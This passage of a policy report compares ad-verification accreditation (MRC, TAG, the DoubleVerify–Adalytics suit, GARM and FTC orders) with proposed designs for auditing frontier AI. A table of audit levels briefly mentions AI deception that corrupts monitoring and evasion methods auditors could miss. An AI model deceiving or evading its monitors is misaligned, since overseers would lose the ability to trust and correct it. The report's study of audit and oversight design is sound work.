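Suspension therefore embarrassed Nielsen and gave its customers something to bargain with, but they kept using its ratings. It would do more damage to a firm that customers could easily replace, or one whose contracts made payment depend on accreditation. The networks, which have seats on the MRC's board, pushed for the suspension because the undercount had cost them money. A verification firm that missed bots would instead benefit them as sellers, since sellers get paid for the extra impressions.

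### TAG's seals for whole companies

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), which three advertising trade associations announced in 2014, certifies companies rather than individual measurements. It awards seals for transparency and for procedures against fraud, malicious ads and unsafe placements. Advertising exchanges, publishers and verification firms can all hold them.

According to PPC Land's *Trustworthy Accountability Group*, a company can qualify for a TAG seal by having an outside auditor check its compliance or by having its own executives attest to it. TAG requires the outside audit for seals that cover Europe, China or a company's worldwide operations. Outside auditors checked 74% of the 2026 seals, and the rest relied on executives' attestations.

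TAG's influence depends on advertisers asking for its seals, and they have begun to do so less. Procter & Gamble used to require certification from its suppliers but now only encourages it. In June 2026 Adweek reported that Google and The Trade Desk had let their seals lapse. TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, described the departures as ordinary turnover and agreed with Google that the company's MRC accreditations overlap with much of what TAG certifies. The overlap reasonably explains Google's decision, but it also gives any company with both less reason to keep paying for TAG's.

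### The senators' complaint

In February 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the MRC about ads on imgbb.com, an image-sharing site (U.S. Senate, 2025). A US child-protection organisation had identified the site in 2021 as hosting child sexual abuse material. Adalytics had found major brands' ads there even though the advertisers used DoubleVerify and IAS. The senators accused the MRC of failing to enforce its own standards, which call for firms to check sites against lists of known illegal sources. They asked how many firms had ever lost accreditation for breaking the rules.

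In a parallel letter, the U.S. Senate (2025) told TAG that at least nine companies with its seal had helped place ads on the site. It also asked whether TAG would allow a certified company to fund an illegal website as long as the ad ran beside harmless content.

DoubleVerify had offered a similar defence. AdExchanger's *Lawmakers demand answers from ad tech vendors allegedly monetizing CSAM* quotes the company's statement that it had measured very few ads on the site, mostly next to "neutral content". This may be true, and it matters to a brand worried about embarrassing screenshots, but it does not answer the senators' objection, because an ad on a harmless page still pays the site's owner.

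Digiday reported later that month that neither the MRC nor TAG had formally responded, though Zaneis was arguing about the issue on LinkedIn. Under its complaints procedure, TAG investigates alleged violations, lets the company submit evidence and appeal, and can withdraw the seal. TAG (2025) reports that it strengthened this procedure during 2024. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, filed a complaint under TAG's rules and asked for a public investigation.

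The MRC's October 2025 policy provides part of an answer, although it does not mention the senators. The duty they quoted comes from the 2018 standard, but under the policy, firms approved only for property-level checks follow the 2012 guidelines. DoubleVerify's 2026 letter cites the 2012 guidelines and not the 2018 standard, so DoubleVerify may well have broken no rule that its accreditation covered. But a firm could have caught this site without checking images, by putting the site's address on a list, and an advertiser would reasonably expect an accredited firm to have done so.

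The episode also shows a weakness in the MRC's membership. Its buyers and sellers have good reasons to care whether an impression was real, and they can press for action when a bad count costs them money, but the victims of abuse are not represented. A body that accredited AI auditors would have the same gap if its only members were developers and their business customers.

### Whether large technology firms control the bodies

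Check My Ads' July 2026 presentation, *How Google, Meta, & Amazon drive the governance of the digital ad industry*, argues that the largest technology companies ultimately control the MRC and TAG. They fund the trade associations that created or help run these bodies, and they pay some of the agencies that help write the standards. Companies outside the system generally don't get to help write the rules, but they can't easily ignore them either, because the Association of National Advertisers' model contract requires an agency's suppliers to hold TAG seals and to either have MRC accreditation or follow the MRC's guidelines.

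The MRC's voting rules partly address concerns about members' influence. A company with five of 170 board seats would have about 3% of the final vote and could not vote on matters in which it had a vested interest. Ivie stressed in testimony that the procedure limits the influence of any one member or segment of the industry. Google also no longer holds TAG's seals, which casts some doubt on the idea that it needs TAG to vouch for it, though it remains a member and could still influence TAG's standards.

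Check My Ads shows that large companies have many chances to influence both bodies, but not that they decide the outcomes. Influence may matter most before the final vote, when a smaller committee reads the audit or drafts a standard. Because the MRC keeps individual votes secret, neither side can prove much about who decides. The MRC could publish how buyers and sellers voted as groups, which would protect individual members and still show whether sellers regularly won.

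### Sound procedures and accurate results

Even a perfectly independent accreditor may not tell advertisers how often a firm is right, which is what they most want to know. Suppose a million impressions include 50,000 from disguised bots. One firm catches 90% of them and reports an invalid rate of 4.5%. Another catches 40% and reports 2%. Both have assessed the risks the MRC lists, built methods to address them, and followed those methods consistently, so both could plausibly gain accreditation. An advertiser might prefer the second firm because it reports less invalid traffic.

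The Media Rating Council (MRC) told Adalytics that its auditors inspect code, analyse data and run test activity through live systems. They also test whether methods for catching disguised bots are effective, so a detector that caught almost nothing should fail. But the MRC does not require a firm to find all disguised bot traffic, and thinks it very likely that a material amount goes undetected. It planned to add some of Adalytics' observations to its tests. DoubleVerify's accreditation letter gives no catch rate for any kind of bot.

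An accreditor can examine a stated error rate as well as a procedure. Google says its YouTube accreditation covers both its brand-safety "processes and controls" and its "advertiser safety error rate", which it discloses. An audited error rate is more useful to an advertiser than an accreditation logo, provided the advertiser can see how Google defines an error.

TAG's decision to restore the brand-safety seal of X, formerly Twitter, shows that a company's procedures can satisfy an accreditor while its results are still disputed. Check My Ads had complained that X had no brand-safety officer and did no internal audits, problems a company can fix by hiring people and filling in reports. When TAG restored the seal, Check My Ads objected that X was still "overrun with hate", according to MediaPost's *TAG Restores X's Brand Safety Seal*. Both could be right, because a company may have all the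 required controls and still host a great deal of offensive content.

A check can also be accurate but measure something that no longer matters much. In July 2026 TAG and two partners studied "AI slop", low-quality pages that machines produce in bulk. Invalid traffic was 0.05% on these pages, compared with 0.32% on clean sites. The slop did better on this test for bots because its visitors were apparently human, even if the content was worthless.

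### Standards for AI auditors

In July 2025, IAS became the first company that the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), an industry auditor, certified for its use of AI. The audit examined IAS's policies, AI oversight and risk management, and whether IAS applied its controls consistently across products. IAS's compliance chief says in AAM's *Setting the Standard for Responsible AI* (2025) that the certificate creates "the highest level of confidence in our products". That claim is too strong. Good governance may help IAS find and correct mistakes, but a well-governed classifier can still make them, for example by rating an article about pumpkin spice lattes as a risk for alcohol.

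IAS also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations and issue these certificates. The two standards form a chain of oversight much like the one in advertising.

| Role | Advertising | AI management |
|---|---|---|
| What someone checks | An ad campaign | How a company manages AI |
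| Who checks it | DoubleVerify | A certification body |
| Rules for the checker | The MRC's standards | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Who approves the checker | The MRC | A national accreditation body, such as the UK's UKAS |

The chain on the right covers how a developer manages its AI work. A certification body could follow ISO/IEC 42006 and correctly certify a developer whose latest model was dangerous, because nobody in the chain has to test the model.

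AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, is closer to the work METR does. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside evaluation. These conditions would help with some of the problems METR faced at Anthropic, which controlled much of what readers could see. They cannot guarantee a good result, since an independent evaluator with excellent access can still choose a poor test.

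The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to raise the quality of the British AI assurance market, which it estimates at 524 companies and about £1 billion a year. It uses "assurance" broadly, for any work that measures and communicates whether an AI system is trustworthy. Officials considered certifying the people who do this work, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms, and chose to start with the people. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of necessary skills, and a professional certificate or register could follow.

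Officials thought it too early to rely on the other two options, certification and accreditation. Methods for checking AI are still developing, and a certificate might imply that experts agree on a method when they don't. Certification can also be slow. Security certificates for computer products typically took six months to a year in one survey, and many firms had decided they cost too much. Accrediting firms requires standards to judge them against, and few exist. UKAS was then running a pilot, but only for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

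Certifying people first makes sense while methods are changing, because a skilled auditor can move to a better test without waiting for a new standard. But a buyer would learn even less about a particular finding from a professional certificate than from the MRC's letter. DoubleVerify's letter lists the measurements the auditors examined, whereas a certified AI auditor could be excellent at testing for bias and know little about biological weapons.

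In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) found similar doubts among 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. They generally supported accreditation or certification but disagreed about who should provide it. Some thought standards would make audits more consistent, while others had found that standards narrowed what auditors examined. *Going pro?* recommends separate certificates for different specialisms, so that an auditor who is competent to assess bias would not be certified to assess biological risks without expertise in biology.

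The MRC's experience supports the worry about narrow standards. Its 2012 guidelines left out images. Its 2018 standard added them, but the MRC did not stop firms from blurring the distinction between the two until 2026. If a standard for testing AI models took eight years to correct, it would be out of date long before the correction.

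## Lawsuits against critics and standard setters

In May 2025 DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over its report that ads were reaching bots. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in April 2026, but no court has decided whether the report was false. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), the industry's main attempt to write shared rules about harmful content, shut down in August 2024, days after the social media platform X sued over an alleged advertising boycott. X lost in the trial court in March 2026 and has appealed.

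### Adalytics as critic and competitor

Adalytics has criticised many of the companies that sell and check online ads, and not only over bots, YouTube and obscene pages. In November 2023 it accused Google of placing search ads on outside websites, some of which carried pornographic or pirated material. Google denied the findings, according to Rijo's *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (2026).

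Adalytics also sells a service that shows advertisers where their ads go, and DoubleVerify regards it as a competitor. In February 2025 the Adalytics website said it released research to "attract new clientele", as Tushnet (2026) notes in a legal blog post, *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*. That motive may influence which findings Adalytics publishes and how it presents them, but it doesn't make the findings wrong, since a bot's record of an ad is equally good evidence whoever publishes it.

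In September 2026 Adalytics agreed to work with part of the industry it criticises, the ad exchange BidSwitch. BidSwitch belongs to the advertising company Criteo and connects more than 200 ad platforms. Adalytics will analyse trading on the exchange and flag suspicious behaviour. BidSwitch will then review the findings and send free recommendations to the supply-side platforms that have opted in.

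The arrangement could give Adalytics better evidence. An exchange handles requests even when no ad is shown, so its records could help show how many bot requests the filters stop, which the study of bots could not. However, BidSwitch earns money from the trading that Adalytics will examine, and Rijo notes that BidSwitch also decides which findings reach its partners. A frontier developer has similar influence when it reviews an evaluator's report before publication. Adalytics and BidSwitch have not disclosed what Adalytics will measure, when the service will start or whether either company is paying the other.

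### What each side argues

DoubleVerify's main complaint is that the report left out the post-serve check. It argues that this omission would lead readers to conclude that its customers routinely pay for ads shown to bots. It objects in particular to the report's sentence about log files and invoices, which suggested that advertisers had paid for such ads. It says that after the report, its share price fell, customers called to ask whether its services worked, and its staff had to spend time responding.

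Adalytics calls the suit a large corporation's attempt to shut down criticism protected by the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. Adalytics argues that the title of its report limits the report's scope to pre-bid filters. It also says it never judged DoubleVerify's overall effectiveness in the report or claimed there that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for particular ads. It believes researchers should settle such disputes by publishing more research.

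According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*, DoubleVerify answers that the disputed statements are factual claims a court can check, not opinions.

Adalytics' argument about the title is stronger than its argument about the bills, because a report that discusses invoices prompts readers to consider who paid, and that depends partly on the post-serve check. DoubleVerify's argument also has a gap, because an advertiser who receives a corrected count may still have to claim the money back.

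### The ruling of 27 April 2026

Adalytics asked Judge Theodore Chuang to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Chuang therefore did not rule on whether Adalytics' report was accurate.

| Claim | What DoubleVerify alleges | Result |
|---|---|---|
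| False advertising | Adalytics misled buyers to promote its own service | May proceed |
| Defamation | The report falsely implied that DoubleVerify's checks fail and its customers pay for bots | May proceed |
| Injurious falsehood | False statements forced DoubleVerify to spend money on a response | May proceed |
| Unfair competition | Adalytics competed by unfair means | May proceed |
| Interference with business | The report damaged future business relationships | Dismissed, but DoubleVerify may try again |

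The last claim failed because DoubleVerify did not identify a specific relationship that the report had harmed.

The false advertising claim depends on whether the report was commercial speech. Chuang remarked that it "reads more like an analysis" than a sales pitch, and it did not promote a specific product. But DoubleVerify alleged that the companies compete, that the report appeared on the website where Adalytics advertises its services, and that Adalytics publishes research to win clients. Chuang found these allegations sufficient for now. To win, DoubleVerify will need evidence that Adalytics published the report to promote its services, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*.

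In its defamation claim, DoubleVerify argues that true statements combined to give a false impression. It did not allege that most of the disputed statements were literally false, and could hardly have done so, since it claims that its pre-bid filter stops 99% of general invalid traffic, which means that some gets through. A claim based on a false impression is hard to establish under Maryland law, because the wording has to suggest that the author intended or endorsed that impression.

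DoubleVerify gave several reasons to think Adalytics knew what it was implying. Adalytics claims expertise in advertising technology, so it should have understood the post-serve check. An article DoubleVerify published two months before the report had put Adalytics on notice. Adalytics also sent a draft to journalists but never asked DoubleVerify for comment.

The report warned readers not to assume that a company was "at fault" because an ad had reached a bot, and not to draw conclusions about cause, intent or scale. Chuang held that these warnings were too general because they did not specifically disclaim the impression DoubleVerify complained about. A plain statement that a later check might remove these ads from the bill would presumably have helped Adalytics much more.

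Chuang also rejected the argument that the report was protected scientific opinion. Although Adalytics used some technical methods, it published the report on its own website, not in a peer-reviewed journal.

The judge also had doubts about DoubleVerify's case. DoubleVerify said some of the ads could have come from customers who had not switched on its pre-bid filter, but did not allege that any material number of customers go without it. Chuang found the allegations about Adalytics' intent sufficient but not "overly compelling".

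This appears to be the latest ruling in the case. If the case continues, each side can demand documents from the other, which might make public the labels and bills that outsiders need to resolve the dispute about bots. A settlement would probably keep them private, and Nielsen, DoubleVerify's new owner, may not want to keep litigating.

The report also put pressure on DoubleVerify. Senator Mark Warner asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice to investigate whether verification firms had misrepresented their ability to detect bots. A pension fund brought a class action against DoubleVerify on behalf of investors.

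### GARM and the lawsuit by X

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association, launched GARM in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. GARM sorted this content into categories such as terrorism and hate speech. Its "brand safety floor" described material that should carry no ads. A separate suitability framework graded milder material by risk, so each advertiser could choose its own limit. An advertiser could then give the same instructions to several platforms and verification firms.

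The floor came to include misinformation. People disagree much more about what counts as misinformation than about what counts as terrorism, and this category later became central to the government's case against the advertising agencies.

X sued the WFA and several advertisers in August 2024. It alleged that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on the platform in November and December 2022, just after Elon Musk bought it, and that dozens more had substantially cut their spending. X said the boycott had cost it billions of dollars. Three weeks before the suit, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee had accused GARM of coordinating to cut off revenue to disfavoured outlets.

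The WFA replied that its standards were voluntary. The advertisers said each had decided independently, and that the complaint did not identify who had agreed to a boycott, or when and where. They called the suit an attempt to win back in court the business X had lost in the market, according to ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025). The timing of the departures fits either account, since 18 companies could have acted together or reacted separately to the same change of owner.

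GARM announced two days after the suit that it was closing because it could not afford to fight (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, welcomed the closure and said that no small group should be able to "monopolize what gets monetized".

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit 19 months later. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* explains that Boyle did not need to decide whether the advertisers had agreed to a boycott, because X had not shown harm to competition. X had not alleged that the advertisers were trying to help a competing platform take over the market, and they had not tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. Under this reasoning, a boycott that hurt only X would not violate antitrust law.

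The WFA settled with X in July 2026 even though it had won in the trial court. It promised not to restart GARM or form "a similar initiative" (WFA, 2026). Neither side has disclosed whether the settlement included a payment or an admission of wrongdoing, according to Prolific North's *Did Elon Musk's X just bring down advertising's biggest brand safety initiative?*.

X is still appealing the dismissal of its suit against 10 advertisers. It calls their conduct an "unusually brazen group boycott", and the Department of Justice sided with X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The advertisers have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. Boyle also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, but without ruling on the merits, so Rumble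 could file it again elsewhere.

### The government's case against shared standards

The FTC has taken antitrust action against the agencies that buy ads for brands. Its first order, in September 2025, was a condition of Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of IPG, a rival agency group. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and in June they filed one against Havas. All four settled, and courts have approved the orders.

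The FTC alleges that the agencies agreed to a common brand safety floor through GARM and another trade group. It argues that without the agreement, the agencies would have competed to offer advertisers better or cheaper ways to avoid bad content. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), whose state joined the case, adds that the standards cost news and opinion sites revenue, and that conservative publishers suffered most.

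The argument about competition has some merit. Suppose each of six agencies has a 10% chance of wrongly excluding a website. The chance that all six exclude it is one in a million if they decide independently, but 10% if they share a list. But a shared definition also saves work, and it gives a publisher one standard to meet and one place to complain.

The agencies settled, so the government did not have to prove any of this. Havas neither admits nor denies the allegations. Its order, the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026), lasts 10 years and applies only in the United States. It restricts decisions based on political viewpoint (including judgements about misinformation), journalistic standards or diversity policies.

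| What Havas might want to do | Does the order allow it? |
|---|---|
| Agree with another agency to avoid a publisher because of its political commentary | No |
| Apply its own list of sites that it thinks publish misinformation | No |
| Apply such a list at an advertiser's express direction | Yes |
| Offer that advertiser's list to another client | No |
| Avoid sites with fraudulent content | Yes |

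The order is narrower than the FTC's announcement, which describes it as a ban on agreements that set common brand safety standards. It bans agreements between agencies that concern publishers' news and their political or social commentary, so it does not obviously prevent a shared rule about pornography. Still, an agency's lawyers might advise it to avoid any joint standard that could provoke another case. Havas must also tell the FTC each year for five years how often publishers appear on clients' politically based exclusion lists, which could discourage clients from asking for such lists.

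NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, says the FTC should not be "the arbiter of political bias". According to MediaPost's article on the Dentsu, Publicis and WPP settlements, it blames lobbying by Newsmax, which it rates well below Fox News. NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the agency had pressured Omnicom into dropping NewsGuard's ratings. An appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026, and the judges asked NewsGuard what harm it had suffered.

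### Government demands for critics' records

The FTC also demanded documents from groups that had criticised platforms or rated news sites. One was Media Matters, a nonprofit that had published an article critical of Musk and X. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025), the FTC asked the group for all its research on social media advertising, the data and code needed to replicate it, its budgets, and many of its communications. The FTC said it needed the material to investigate collusive boycotts.

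A request for data and code can be reasonable, since an outsider would need both to check a study. But in August 2025 a district judge blocked the FTC's demand, finding that the FTC had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus". Two of three appeals judges refused to lift the block that October. The FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index in April 2026, after it had settled with the agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The appeals court dismissed the FTC's appeal on 4 May, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, so it never issued a final decision on whether the demand was lawful.

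### Legal risks for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator that publishes a critical report could face claims like DoubleVerify's. The closest parallel would be a company that sells AI audits and claims in published research that a rival's audits miss dangerous behaviour. A nonprofit that sells nothing would be harder to sue for false advertising, but it could still face a defamation claim.

The prospect of a lawsuit can deter a critic who would probably win. Suppose a small evaluator expects a report to bring in $200,000 of new work, and defending the report in court would cost $2 million. A 10% chance of a lawsuit would cancel the expected gain. GARM's closure suggests that even an organisation backed by large companies may decide that a defence costs too much.

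A developer's terms of service may also forbid researchers from testing its AI models as ordinary users. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. They proposed that developers promise to protect good-faith safety research from both. This would help, but someone would have to decide which research was in good faith, and a developer's promise would not stop a rival auditor from suing.

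An evaluator that works with the developer has permission to run its tests but may have to accept limits on what it publishes, as METR did at Anthropic. A developer that can remove material has less reason to sue, but readers learn less.

Evaluators could instead show the developer a draft and publish its reply without giving it a veto. If Adalytics had done this, DoubleVerify could have explained the post-serve check before publication and identified the examples that did not contain its tags. Adalytics would also have removed one of the allegations that helped the defamation claim survive. The main drawback is that a hostile company would have time to prepare a lawsuit or a publicity campaign. A short deadline for comment would limit this problem, though a developer may need longer to fix a security flaw described in the report.

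### When AI developers agree on safety standards

Antitrust law could also limit cooperation between AI developers. Suppose four frontier developers agree that none will release a model that scores above a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge until an outside auditor approves it. The agreement would stop them from rushing safety checks to launch first. It would also make customers wait longer and prevent the developers from competing by releasing sooner.

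Boyle's ruling would probably not protect such an agreement. The advertisers were customers who had allegedly agreed not to buy from one seller, whereas the developers would be competing sellers who had agreed to hold back their products. Antitrust law generally treats agreements between competing sellers with more suspicion. A safety reason may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

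Developers could reduce the risk by agreeing on how to run a test and letting each company decide what to do with the result. They would lose some of the benefit, because a developer could still release a model that its competitors would have held back. This approach also would not rule out a lawsuit, since the WFA was sued even though it said that GARM's members were free to ignore GARM's standards.

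The legal risk of a standard also depends on its subject. The FTC's orders restrict judgements about politics and misinformation but still let ad agencies avoid fraud. GARM had put terrorism and misinformation in the same framework, and when it closed, advertisers lost their shared forum for both. A body that writes standards for AI audits could keep tests for cyberattacks separate from tests for political bias, which would make a dispute about bias less likely to end the work on cyberattacks.

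A law that requires audits would protect developers more firmly than a private agreement, because each would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors. The Havas order makes a similar exception for restrictions that the law requires. The Illinois audit law offers only part of this protection because each developer writes its own safety framework, so developers that wanted a common limit on dangerous abilities would still have to agree on one themselves.

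The Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws makes this harder. If the task force President Trump ordered overturned state audit requirements, developers would have to rely more on voluntary agreements, which the FTC and the Department of Justice could challenge under antitrust law.

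## Proposed designs for an AI audit market

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when outsiders may examine their models and how closely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, advises that they may choose whatever timing and depth are most likely to produce useful results. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed four main designs that would limit this freedom. Private auditors could state how thoroughly they had checked a developer. Governments could license private verifiers. Governments could also run the most sensitive tests themselves. Insurers could require an audit before covering a developer.

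| | Stated assurance levels | Licensed verifiers | Public testing | Insurers' audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | A public body, which may do the work itself | The insurer |
| Who pays? | Usually the developer, except at the highest levels | Usually the developer | Taxpayers and developers | The insurer, out of premiums |
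| What access does the auditor get? | More at each level | Whatever the law or contract provides | Deep access, which the law guarantees | Whatever the insurer demands |
| Who sees the full findings? | The developer's leaders and sometimes regulators | Varies from law to law | The public body | The insurer and the developer |
| What follows a bad audit? | Repairs, and perhaps lost customers | Anything from advice to a court order | Action by a regulator | A higher premium or no cover |

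### Audits at four levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors label each audit with one of four levels, to show readers how much the auditor had checked directly and how much it had taken on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
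| 2 | Months | Key systems in more depth, test logs, safety records and staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample, and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

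A level 1 auditor might test a model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor would also rerun some of the developer's tests and check that its staff had followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become practical in 2027, but only with heavy investment.

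METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews and internal records, as a level 2 audit would, but METR did not test the newest models itself.

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, including the models they use only internally. A developer might loosen a filter the week after an audit, so the proposal would have each finding list the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change.

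Under their independence rules, a lead auditor could not own shares in the developer, and an audit firm would keep its audits separate from any consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit for one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited five frontier developers for equal fees and did nothing else would get 20% from each, so the limit might have to be higher in AI. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but the new Illinois and California laws still let the developer pay.

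The developer's board and senior executives would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The developer could fix problems before publication, which is sensible, but a summary that described only the repaired system would hide how often the developer's own checks had failed.

In this design, a poor audit result has no automatic consequences. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers and insurers will react, and they want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. They also propose a nonprofit overseer that could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit US public companies.

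### Private verifiers with a government licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, instead of writing technical rules that would soon be out of date. It licenses private regulators that compete to achieve those outcomes. Every company covered by the rules must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

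Competition among verifiers could make checks cheaper and better, or more lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one government-designated agency could go to another. Licensing verifiers prevents this only if the government can tell an efficient verifier from a lenient one. Suppose a careful verifier's only client has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless verifier's only client has a 3% chance. There is about an 82% chance that neither client causes a disaster in five years, which would leave the two verifiers with equally clean records.

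Recent laws and bills adopt the proposed licensing of verifiers, but the state measures do not make hiring one mandatory. The table uses Kalkar and colleagues' survey of US legislation.

| Measure | Status | Who approves verifiers | Audits of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Voluntary |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Voluntary pilot |
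| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Twice a year for very large developers |

Virginia has ordered a study, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*).

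California's law is the most developed of the state schemes. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for approving verifiers. A verifier can charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law gives verifiers no right of access and does not require them to publish their findings. Verifiers must instead report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes in their funding. The agency can suspend verifiers for failings such as conflicts of interest or lax cybersecurity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

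Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, promoted the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have had a new commission oversee the scheme, and audits could have tested a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final law drops both and defines an audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An approved verifier must know how to assess an AI system's risks, but it could complete an audit as the law defines it without testing whether a model is dangerous.

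A companion law creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bars anyone not on it from doing these audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Separate regimes could mean duplicate work for developers, although SB 813 requires the agency to accept audits done for similar rules where practicable. California will approve auditors but, unlike Illinois, won't require audits. Illinois won't approve auditors.

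Proposals differ most over what should happen after an audit finds a problem. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that the Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, whereas OpenAI would give it only an advisory role. But Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic's draft bill allows action only against an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

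The federal draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would weaken the deterrent against leniency, because a careless auditor would have less to lose if someone exposed it. But Brundage and colleagues point out that without protection, a small auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest models, since one lawsuit could cost far more than its fee. They prefer protecting only auditors who follow accepted practices.

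### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. It divides each audit into designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it, and identifies who does each part. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise them.

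Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with few companies, severe or uncertain risks, sensitive evidence, and claims that were costly to verify. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could test models from the outside and audit security and company practices. The public body could also appoint auditors from a pool according to their expertise. Taxes and industry fees would provide the funding, and a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

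The comparison describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the auditing works. Governments may test aircraft themselves because they are better at it, or because voters demand it after crashes. Aviation also shows that public oversight can weaken. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

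Brundage and colleagues favour a mostly private market. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and are slow to adapt when models change. Kalkar and colleagues add that public agencies face salary caps and political upheaval. A private firm can match a developer's pay and expand as soon as it has customers. Brundage and colleagues also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI, since the government will already be writing and enforcing the rules.

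Ad verification supports the claim about speed, since private firms were selling checks years before guidelines existed for auditing them. But during those years, customers had no standard for judging the checks they bought. The claim about staffing is weaker, because the UK AI Security Institute is larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. And no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, as an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, points out.

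### Audits that insurers demand

An insurer that covered a developer's liability could choose an auditor and require the developer to give the auditor access as a condition of the policy. It could set the premium according to the findings, and exclude certain harms or refuse cover after a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, meaning that insurers are the right parties to hire them. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of the co-authors work, has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

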